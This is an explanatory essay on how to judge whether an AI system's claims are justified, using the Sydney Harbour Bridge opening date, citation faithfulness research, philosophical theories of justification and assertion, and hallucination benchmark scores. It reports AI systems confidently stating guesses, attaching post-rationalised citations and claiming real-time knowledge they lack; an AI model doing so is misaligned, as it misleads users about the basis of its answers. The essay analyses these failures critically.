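# Epistemic grounding of AI outputs: how to tell whether an AI system's claims are justified

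## What it means for an AI system's claim to be grounded

Epistemic grounding is the relation between a claim and the evidence or process that justifies it. It matters for AI systems because a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and research assistants, can state something true without having a good reason for it, or without being able to show the reason. This is a problem for developers who want their systems' claims to be based on evidence, and for anyone who has to decide whether to believe an answer.

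A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and one sentence often contains several. "Jack Lang opened the Sydney Harbour Bridge in March 1932, after almost a decade of construction" makes claims about a person, a date and a duration. A source may support the date but contain nothing about the duration.

The older problem of symbol grounding is different because it concerns how words get their meaning. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a system's words could refer to the world even if the system had no way to detect and repair a new mistake.

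### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the probability of each possible next word, and they are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across huge amounts of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday,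 so a model that has not learned the date in training may still produce a plausible one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of a colleague on the team, Adam Kalai, they got three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such output hallucination, meaning a statement presented as fact without basis in the world or in the given source.

Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without consulting a document. The opening year of a famous bridge appears on many web pages, so a current model can very probably produce it. But the weights don't record which pages the year came from. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes an attempt to trace predictions to their origin through influential training examples and, separately, through individual neurons,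 the small computing units of the network. The two methods gave different explanations of which knowledge was responsible.

Context is the text the model receives along with the question. It can include a document the user pastes in or passages a search has found. Unlike the weights, the context changes with each question.

Retrieval-augmented generation fills the context by searching a collection for relevant passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question a retriever, a component that scores passages by how well they match the question, picked out the best few. A generator, a language model with 400 million weights, then wrote the answer with those passages in its context. In their notation the probability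 of the next token is

pθ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the next token, x the question, z a retrieved passage, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ the answer so far and θ the weights. Take z away and what remains is a model answering from memory. Put z back and the weights are still there, and nothing in the formula forces the next token to depend on the passage.

Their results show this mixture. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages, and others from memory. In a different test, the system wrote quiz questions about Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved passage mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and that passage had most of the weight in the calculation as the system wrote "Sun". After that, no passage had much more weight than another. When the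 researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a model without retrieval, it completed the title. The system therefore seems to have taken the start of the title from a passage and the rest from memory.

Many current systems use far larger models and search the live web, often several times before answering. They still draw on both memory and context, and Augenstein concludes that researchers have a poor understanding of how and when a model uses or ignores the passages in its context.

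A citation points from a claim to a source. In some systems the model writes citations as it writes the answer, while in others a separate step looks for supporting documents once the answer is complete. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a citation lets the reader check a claim against the evidence in the source instead of having only the model's testimony. The reader can't do this if the source does not exist or cannot be opened, and the check fails if the source does not support the claim.

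### One claim in five cases

Suppose someone asks an AI system when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The right answer is 1932. The National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge* dates the formal opening to 19 March of that year. The table lists five ways the system might reach its answer. The travel page in the last row is invented.

| What happened | Answer | Is it true? | Does the cited source support it? | Did the model rely on that source? |
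| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model took the year from the museum's page and cited the page | 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model produced the year from memory, and the system added a citation to the museum's page afterwards | 1932 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model produced the year from memory and cited a page that lists only the bridge's dimensions | 1932 | Yes | No | No |
| The model produced the year from memory and cited nothing | 1932 | Yes | No source | No source |
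| The model took the year from a travel page with the wrong date and cited the page | 1934 | No | Yes | Yes |

A claim is true if it describes the world correctly. A passage supports a claim if a reader who accepts the passage should accept the claim. The passage can do this even if it is false, which is why the travel page supports 1934. A model relies on a source if the source influenced it in producing the claim.

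Almost any of these properties can be present without the others. The citation to the page of dimensions accompanies a true claim but does not support it. The travel page supports a false claim. The citation that the system added afterwards supports a claim that the model would have made anyway. A model can also rely on a page that does not support its claim. Construction of the bridge ended in January 1932. If a model reads a page that gives only this fact, and writes that the bridge opened in 1932, it has taken the year from the page. But a reader who accepts the page should not yet accept the claim, since a finished bridge can stay closed for months.

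*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation correctness from citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the cited source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also influenced the model in producing it. A citation attached to a claim that the model produced from memory is post-rationalised, though it may still be correct. The citation for 1934 is both correct and faithful, even though the answer is wrong, because the error is in the source. Whether a study counts that answer as a hallucination depends on whether it compares answers with the world or with the documents supplied.

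A model that has the right date in memory may still accept a wrong one from a page it is given. Augenstein reports an experiment in which her group put manipulated passages in the context and measured how far models' answers shifted on questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts in dispute. Answers about unchanging facts, such as the year a bridge opened, were the easiest to overturn. The danger in practice depends on how often a search brings up a bad page. Her group also studied real search material and found that passages conflicting with a model's memory were rare in it, and that artificial test sets had exaggerated their importance.

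### What the text of an answer can show

An answer drawn from the museum's page can be identical to one where the model added the citation afterward. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Germany's capital. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then matched it to a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so they conclude that judging faithfulness requires knowing how the model produced the answer as well as what it wrote.

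*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about meaning. A grounded speaker and an ungrounded one can produce identical strings, so grounding is a property of the speaker that the text does not preserve. The same argument applies to evidence. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can report this after a calibrated test, with logs and standards that would expose an error, while a model working from text alone can produce the same sentence because numbers of that size are common in such reports. The sentence would be true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's claim is based on a measurement.

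A reader can use independent sources to check whether the bridge opened in 1932, and can open the citation to check whether the page supports that date. In the answer, the citation to the page of dimensions looks as good as the museum's, but anyone who opens it will see at once that the page doesn't support the date. Both checks take time, but neither requires access to the model.

Reliance is harder to establish. A log of what entered the context can rule it out, since a model cannot have taken the year from a page it never received in training or in context. If the page was in the context, however, the log does not show whether the model used it. Inspecting the computation directly is also difficult. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes strategies that models acquire in training and that are spread over billions of computations for every word, and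 the company says it does not understand most of what its models do. Asking the model why it gave an answer produces more text of the same kind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* describes this reply as a justification at the level of content, with no trace of the internal activations. Researchers therefore test reliance by experiment, for instance by altering the source and checking whether the answer changes.

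### Reliable answers and lucky ones

A correct citation can be enough for some readers even if it is post-rationalised, meaning that the model didn't use the source to produce the claim. Someone who wants only the year the bridge opened can read it on the museum's page.

Whether a system relied on the source it cites starts to matter when the reader cannot check every claim, or when the facts change. If the claim is about the bridge's toll rather than its opening date, a system that reads the amount from the operator's current page will follow the next price rise. A system that produces the amount from memory may be right today, but after the rise it may cite the same page for a wrong amount. In experiments that Augenstein describes, models were less likely to use the context to update facts that change regularly. Claims can also be hard to check in medicine and law. Wallat and colleagues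 note that the documents in these fields are complex enough that a simple check of support may miss an error, so it helps to know whether the model used them properly.

A reader who cannot see the basis for an answer cannot tell whether it is reliable or lucky. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not have someone's birthday and guesses 10 September. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and if it is right, it reads exactly like an answer from a birth register. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a system that has no access to tracking data but tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday. The claim is unjustified even if the package arrives then.

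A fluent explanation does not show that a claim is grounded. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two engineering tasks, compiler optimisation and the tuning of settings for machine learning. Where the causes of success were hard to observe, the models often chose actions that worked but explained them incorrectly. The rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. Where the causes were easy to observe, the gap reversed, and the models often diagnosed problems correctly but failed to fix them. The explanations were coherent in both settings, so a reader could not have told from the prose whether a successful action had a correct explanation. Chacón Sartori uses "grounding" more narrowly, for a match between an explanation and measured effects, and two tasks are a weak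 basis for a general law.

The answer "1932", given without a source, is the hardest of the five cases to judge. TDWI's *Grounding*, an introduction for data professionals, would count it as ungrounded because nothing outside the model anchors it. Under the wider definition used here, this is open to disagreement, because some theories of justification accept a reliable process as enough. A model that almost never errs on the opening dates of famous bridges has such a process, while a guessed birthday does not come from one. But the same model may give a year in the same tone when asked about a footbridge in a country town, and the reader can't tell that the process is no longer reliable.

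## Choosing a standard of justification

Whether the bare answer "1932" is justified depends on what counts as a justification. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists in *Defining Knowledge* and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. One definition requires a true belief that fits with everything else the system believes, and another requires a true belief with some justification. The paper suggests that a language model's justification might be the training texts that influenced the answer, a written chain of reasoning, a cited source, or a probability from a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. A system may be able to supply one of these but not the others.

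Four standards cover most of what people ask for when they want a claim to be justified. The first is that a reliable process produced the claim. The second is that an identified source supports it. The third is that the claim is based on that source, not just presented alongside it. The fourth is that the speaker can defend the claim, revise it and be held to it. Philosophers developed these standards for people, so each needs some adaptation to fit a language model.

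### A reliable process

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the process that caused it. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because most of the beliefs they produce are true, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't because they often produce false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls this theory process reliabilism. The theory doesn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true, only that it is well above half and may be less than 100%.

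A conclusion reached by inference is justified if the reasoning usually leads from true premises to true conclusions and the premises were also justified. A search system that copies dates from web pages without error meets the first condition, but it still answers 1934 if the travel page is wrong. Whether that answer is justified depends on how the travel page got its date.

Reliabilism is attractive for language models because Goldman left open whether a person with a justified belief can state the justification, or even knows that the belief is justified. Many people know when a famous bridge opened but not where they learned it. A model's weights don't record where the date came from either, but for a reliabilist this need not make the model's answer unjustified. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes the reliabilist view that a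 system that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs without understanding what truth is. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, says that models come close to this standard because they reliably pass on information that people established earlier. But Hila denies that they have reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons for what one states.

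The main difficulty for reliabilism is deciding which type of process to assess for reliability. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief belongs to countless types, including vision, identifying trees by leaf shape, and processes that take place indoors. These types differ in reliability, so the theory can't be used to judge her belief until someone picks one.

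The bridge example raises the same problem. Suppose a model is right on 60% of all factual questions, 90% of questions about bridges and 99% of questions about world-famous bridges. The answer "1932" belongs to all three classes, so its reliability could be any of these numbers. Conee and Feldman require that a solution follow a general rule, give plausible verdicts, and not implicitly rely on evidence by using a type such as "belief based on adequate evidence". They considered the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

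The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several reliabilist replies. Jack Lyons proposes describing the process as a complete algorithm together with every condition that affects how it runs, such as lighting for vision. For a language model, those conditions might include how often a fact appeared in the training text, though nobody can yet list them all. In a later reply, Goldman argues that a spectator who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can call her method reliable without being able to describe it. This works because she shoots in roughly the same way each time. A model may produce the dates of famous bridges and country footbridges in different ways, so a good record on one is weak evidence about the other. It is therefore sensible to score the model on a narrow class of questions that resemble the one at hand, and to fix the class before seeing the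 results.

Another objection is that a belief produced by a reliable process can still be unjustified if the person has no reason to trust that process. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has any such power, who comes to believe that the President is in New York. Most people feel that Norman's belief is unjustified. A reader who gets "1932" from an unfamiliar chatbot is in a similar position, and a published record of the chatbot's accuracy would give the reader some evidence that it is reliable.

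However, the record has to come from outside the source being judged. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver, Roxanne, reads her fuel gauge, believes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and counts each reading as another success for the gauge. Her method could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. Asking a model whether its earlier answers were right comes close to the same mistake if the model has nothing else to check them against.

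### Support from an identified source

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether belief, disbelief or suspending judgement is justified.

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified by the believer's own evidence. A citation gives the reader that evidence, which is the standard's main practical strength when people apply it to AI systems. The museum's page justifies a reader in believing that the bridge opened in 1932, however the model came up with the year. Evidentialists can also easily explain why Norman's belief about where the President is isn't justified, since he has no evidence about it.

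The answer that cites the museum's page meets this standard, even if the system attached the page afterwards. The answer that cites the page of dimensions fails, as does the answer with no citation. The travel page is an awkward case because it supports 1934. The best reply is that justification depends on the evidence as a whole, so one supporting passage isn't enough. A reader who has both the travel page and the museum's page should not believe 1934. A checker who reads only the cited passage will miss the conflicting evidence, and a system that searches until it finds a page that supports its answer can pass such a check nearly every time.

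A claim can also have a supporting source and still be true only by luck. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In a well-known example given by Fierro and colleagues, John looks into a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing elsewhere in the field, where he can't see it.

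The bridge example can also produce a Gettier case. Suppose the author of a web page knew only that construction ended in January 1932, assumed that the bridge opened the same year, and wrote without qualification that it opened in 1932. A model then repeats the year and cites the page. The claim is true, the page supports it, and the model relied on the page. But if the bridge had stayed closed until 1933, the author would still have written 1932.

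Some philosophers therefore add a condition on knowledge called sensitivity: if the claim had been false, the person would not have believed it. The model's answer fails this condition. An evidentialist can accept that result and reply that Gettier cases concern knowledge, and that the reader was still justified in believing the date was 1932. This seems right, but it doesn't help an auditor much. The answer passes checks for both truth and support, so an auditor will discover the problem only by asking where the page got its date.

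### A claim based on its evidence

A person can have excellent evidence for a belief but hold it for some other reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Arthur who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows logically, but who believes the third only because he hopes it is true. His belief in the third isn't justified, because his good grounds for it played no part in producing it. Philosophers call the missing connection between grounds and belief the basing relation.

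A model that produces "1932" from memory and has the museum's page attached afterwards is in Arthur's position, because good grounds exist but the answer isn't based on them. Chacón Sartori argues that a proper basing relation has to link an AI system's explanations to what the system does, even when the explanations are coherent and match the measured facts.

The argument for requiring a belief to be based on the evidence is that otherwise it may not change when the evidence does. Arthur would go on believing what he hopes for even if he lost his grounds, and a system that gives the bridge's toll from memory will keep giving the old toll after the next increase. Basing isn't enough without support, though, because a model can base its answer on a page that doesn't support it.

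Basing a belief on evidence is hard to define. Causal influence is not enough, because Arthur might start from his good grounds, reason badly and reach the right conclusion by accident. A model could likewise open the museum's page and take "1932" from a line about the end of construction, without using the line about the opening. Juan Comesaña argues that any attempt to define basing runs into the generality problem or something very like it. If he is right, evidentialists cannot use that problem against reliabilists, because their own theory requires beliefs to be based on evidence.

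Researchers may struggle to tell what a model's answer is based on when the page agrees with what the model has memorized, because either may be enough to produce the answer. If they remove the page, the model may still answer "1932" even if the page contributed the first time. If they instead change the year on the page and the answer changes to match, they have shown that the page can influence the answer. This is good evidence that the original answer was based on the page, but it does not prove it.

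Chacón Sartori uses what he calls epistemic functionalism to reply to the objection that a model has no reasons and so cannot base anything on them. On this view, words such as "grounded" apply literally to a model's outputs, but whether they apply depends on what the outputs do and how they relate to measurable facts, with no assumption about inner experience. An answer is then based on a passage if it depends on the passage in the right way, and experiments can provide evidence about whether it does.

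### Answerability

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) lists the usual obligations of people who make a claim. They should defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots already behave like this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

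Reynolds has a broader notion of answerability that does not depend on conversation. A claim is answerable if a mismatch between the claim and the facts can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws it. He distinguishes derivative answerability from live answerability. The year 1932 in a model's memory may have derivative answerability, because over the decades people corrected mistaken dates in books and articles, and training preserved the results. A toll increase after training cannot reach the model's memory, so claims about it need live answerability, which is a current route from the facts to the output. Running code provides such a route, since a model can write a function, run it, read the error message and revise the function.

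A live route corrects errors only if evidence reaches the system, the check is sufficiently independent of what it checks, it is possible to tell what went wrong, and the revision is an improvement. Reynolds applies these conditions to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and reviewers. The same model can therefore be answerable for the bridge's toll in a product where it can search the operator's site, but not in one where it can't.

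This standard suits claims that nobody can fully check in advance. The answer 1934 is wrong, but a good arrangement would correct it. When a user produces the museum's page, the system compares it with the travel page and changes its answer. But unless the operator stores the correction, it lasts only for that conversation, and the next user gets 1934 again.

A model can also retract claims too easily. *The Polite Liar* reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. That retraction was correct, but a model that gives way to any challenge would also withdraw "1932" if a user insisted on 1934, so its retractions would carry no information. A fair test includes challenges to both right and wrong answers, using both good and bad reasons.

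It is harder to say what it would mean to hold a model to a claim. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. On this view, the museum could make its own chatbot's answers count by standing behind them, but an answer that nobody stands behind isn't testimony, even if it is fluent and accurate.

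### Whether a model asserts anything

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true. An actor who says "the bridge is on fire" on stage has not asserted it, so nobody would accuse the actor of lacking evidence. If language models don't make assertions either, some criticism of their outputs may mistakenly treat them as assertions.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and that the asserter must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. They argue that a model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement because its outputs need only be probable text. Further training for correctness, or for agreement with sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that the model still can't be sanctioned.

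Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions, on this account, require people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints through its feedback button. It responds to its loss of credibility but asserts nothing, because the loss doesn't harm it. A chatbot trained on people's ratings is in the same position unless it has interests, which Butlin and Viebahn suggest would probably require consciousness or caring about something.

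Williams and Bayne see a dilemma over whether chatbots make assertions, because neither side can easily dismiss the other's case. Chatbots seem to do more than simulate assertion, since they switch between stating facts and telling stories, and people call a false sentence a hallucination only when the chatbot presented it as fact. But chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion.

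They reject two compromises. One treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. But usually no one has a particular message to send through a general-purpose chatbot. The other treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, which puts chatbots on the same level as pocket calculators.

Williams and Bayne's own solution is proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although her grasp of words, minds and norms is partial. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots have a different mixture of partial abilities, which also makes their outputs borderline cases of assertion. Some of the research they cite on models' grasp of other minds dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but the case for a graded category doesn't depend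 on those results.

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that present models do not make assertions. On his account, people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give the listener's goal its proper weight and to speak accordingly. In a joint activity, a speaker who has this respect for a listener is owed it in return. He argues that people do not owe it to language models, so models cannot have it for people and therefore cannot cooperate or assert.

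A defender of machine assertion might claim only that models make "quasi-assertions", which pass on information in the same way as assertions but without the mental states. For example, an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from assertion. This argument depends on the premise that people owe models no respect in return, which anyone who thinks current models may have moral standing won't accept.

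### The norm of assertion

Philosophers also disagree about what rule assertions must meet. According to the knowledge norm, speakers may assert only what they know. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, sets out three rival rules: that the claim must be true, that the speaker must have justification for believing it, and that the speaker must believe it.

Timothy Williamson and Matthew Benton defend the knowledge norm, the rule that people should assert only what they know. Part of Benton's case is that "Whales are mammals, but I don't know that they are" sounds contradictory, although both halves could be true. Benton explains this by saying that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert because the norm requires them to know it. Graham replies that there are other explanations. Perhaps a plain statement contains a silent "I know" as part of its meaning,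 in which case the oddity is evidence about what statements mean, not about when people may make them.

Experiments conflict on whether a false assertion breaks the rule when the speaker has good reasons for it. John Turri asked people about Maria, a watch collector who consults her extremely accurate inventory and reads that she owns a certain Rolex. When the inventory was wrong, more than 80% of participants answered that she should not tell her guest that she has one, compared with only 3% when it was right. This looks like strong evidence that such assertions do break the rule. But Graham describes a later study by Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann, who repeated the experiment and then asked people what they had meant. Of those who had to choose one explanation, 64% answered that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth without breaking any rule, and 35% answered that she would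 also break a rule. Most of this group had judged whether the assertion would succeed rather than whether Maria was allowed to make it.

The choice of norm changes what counts as a fault in an AI system. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer "1934" from the travel page, and correctly guesses someone's birthday. Both answers are faults under the knowledge norm, but only 1934 is a fault under the truth norm. Under the justification norm, the guess is a fault, but 1934 may be excusable if the travel page looked trustworthy. The belief norm can't be applied to either answer until someone has shown that the model has beliefs. Calling an output unwarranted, as opposed to false, therefore requires the knowledge norm or the justification norm.

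If models assert, criticism of an unjustified claim applies to the model's own speech act. If they are proto-asserters, people can hold them to the norms of assertion in part, much as they correct a child. If they assert nothing, they have broken no rule of assertion, and critics must direct the complaint elsewhere. A police department that issues fines through an AI system has endorsed the system's outputs in advance, so a groundless fine is the department's fault. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually hasn't endorsed its outputs in this way, which leaves a gap in responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close this gap, so people must either deny that chatbots speak or widen the notion of responsibility.

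### The claim that models cannot justify anything

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and deny that language models are epistemic agents. They describe each answer as one path through a huge network of possible next words. The rule for choosing the next word doesn't refer to truth, so true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. More data and larger models improve the probabilities but don't add a step that weighs evidence. In their view, even search tools make a system more convincing without giving it knowledge.

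Epistemia is a name for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. A search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, and the user feels they know something without having judged the evidence.

The argument about models is weaker than the argument about users. The sampling rule ignores truth, but the computation that produces the probabilities might still track it. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting the activity along these patterns, the researchers could make the models treat false statements as true. Other researchers urge caution about calling such patterns beliefs, but the finding is evidence against the idea that nothing inside a model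 separates truth from falsehood.

A reliabilist can also accept the whole description of text generation and reject the conclusion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow that outputs are grounded when the model's probabilities happen to match the facts, or when outside mechanisms constrain them. If the match is stable across a class of questions, it is no longer a coincidence, and a reliabilist would count those outputs as justified. Someone who thinks justification requires weighing reasons would still say they are not.

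The other reply is that people can assess outputs without ascribing beliefs to the system. *The Polite Liar* treats an output as a knowledge claim if the system presents it as justified and reliable. The claim is warranted if its confidence matches the evidence available to the system. By this test, a system without a clock makes an unwarranted claim when it confidently states the time in Tokyo, whether or not it has beliefs. Marchal and colleagues also set aside whether AI agents form justified beliefs. They base trust on demonstrated competence, honest habits of inquiry, and whether others can show the outputs to be wrong.

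This approach lets an auditor mark an answer as unwarranted even though philosophers haven't settled what a belief is. It does not determine who is to blame. It also does not remove the worry about Epistemia, because a user can accept a well-grounded answer as passively as a groundless one.

### Learning from a source that does not know

One natural view of testimony is that speakers pass on knowledge they already have. So if a model knows nothing, it may seem that nobody can learn anything from it.

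Sanford Goldberg's work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, gives this picture some support. Suppose a witness forms a true belief in a way that falls just short of justification, then tells a friend, who handles the testimony properly. Goldberg argues that the friend still doesn't know, because the weakness in the witness's belief carries over. In the same way, a user who reads a chatbot's answer carefully would inherit any unreliability in how the chatbot produced it.

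But the problem in Goldberg's case is that the source is unreliable, and a source can be reliable without knowing anything. A guide at the bridge might privately doubt the official opening date of 1932 but recite it because it is in the script. The guide doesn't believe the date and so doesn't know it. A visitor who hears it can plausibly still come to know it, since the script goes back to people who checked.

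Almotahari suggests that language models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, from which people can learn things. People learn the time from clocks even though clocks don't know it. Hila's account fits this view well, since it treats the model as passing on what others have already justified.

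An indicator requires more of its user than an informant does, because someone who trusts an informant can rely partly on the informant's honesty and accountability. Someone who reads a clock depends on the clock being reliable, and if there are signs that it may have stopped, they need some reason to think it still works. A person can therefore learn a bridge's opening year from a model that reliably gets such dates right.

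### Which standard to apply

The right standard depends on who will use the claim and what they can check. A reader who wants one date needs a source that supports it. A company whose system answers thousands of questions that nobody will check needs to know how reliable the process that produces the answers is. Where facts change, answers should be based on current sources. If mistakes will harm people, someone must be accountable for them, and there must be a way to correct them. Many uses call for more than one standard, and a test of one standard is a poor substitute for a test of another.

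| Standard | Test that would show it is met | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable process | Score the system on a class of similar questions, fixed in advance | Whether this particular answer is one of the errors, and whether another class of questions would give a different score |
| Support from a source | Open the source and judge whether someone who accepts it should accept the claim | Whether the source is right, whether better sources disagree, and whether the model used it |
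| Basing on the source | Change or remove the source and see whether the answer changes | Whether the source is right, and whether memory alone would have produced the original answer |
| Answerability | Challenge right and wrong answers with good and bad evidence, check whether corrections last, and find out who accepts responsibility | Errors that nobody has noticed, and whether the claim had good grounds when the system made it |

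## Why benchmark accuracy does not show grounding

Developers usually report a model's factual knowledge as an accuracy score, the share of a fixed set of questions that it answers correctly. In a closed-book test the model has no documents and no search tool, so its answers come from parametric memory. A grader, often a second model, compares each answer with a reference answer.

A high score is evidence that the model is reliable on questions like those in the test, but it is little evidence of anything else about grounding. A grader that checks only the year would give the same mark to all four of the earlier "1932" answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, whatever they cited.

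Accuracy also counts lucky guesses. On a test with ten options per question, a model that knows half of the answers and picks at random for the rest will score about 55%. The score does not separate the roughly five points earned by guessing from the fifty earned by knowledge, or show that the model answers even when it has no basis for choosing an option.

### A benchmark with a penalty for wrong answers

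Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tried to measure knowledge and guessing separately in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones.

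One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader records an abstention. Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

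hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives results on a revised version of the benchmark, which the company released in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that out of every 100 questions, the model got 22 wrong (68 − 46) and declined or got partly right another 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of these 32 questions that it got wrong, was therefore about 69%.

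By comparison, an invented model that gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 48, has an accuracy 18 points lower, but a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 2/50, or 4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a real model, has a similar profile. It has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving the formulas for c and i gives about 58.6 questions right and 4.6 wrong.

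| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Invented model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 4% | 4% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate of the three models but does worst on this measure. About one in four of its definite answers to these questions was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

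Accuracy can also rise without improving the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the first version of the test, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, while its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. By the formulas above, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and also 1.8 more wrong ones. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score with 20, which implies about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

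### What a hallucination rate means

A low hallucination rate can be as misleading as high accuracy. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On a leaderboard from about September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual knowledge. A high rate can also mislead. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer.

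The net score has a similar weakness, because a model that always abstains gets 0. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, such a model would have ranked fourth out of 36, because only three models scored above zero. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions.

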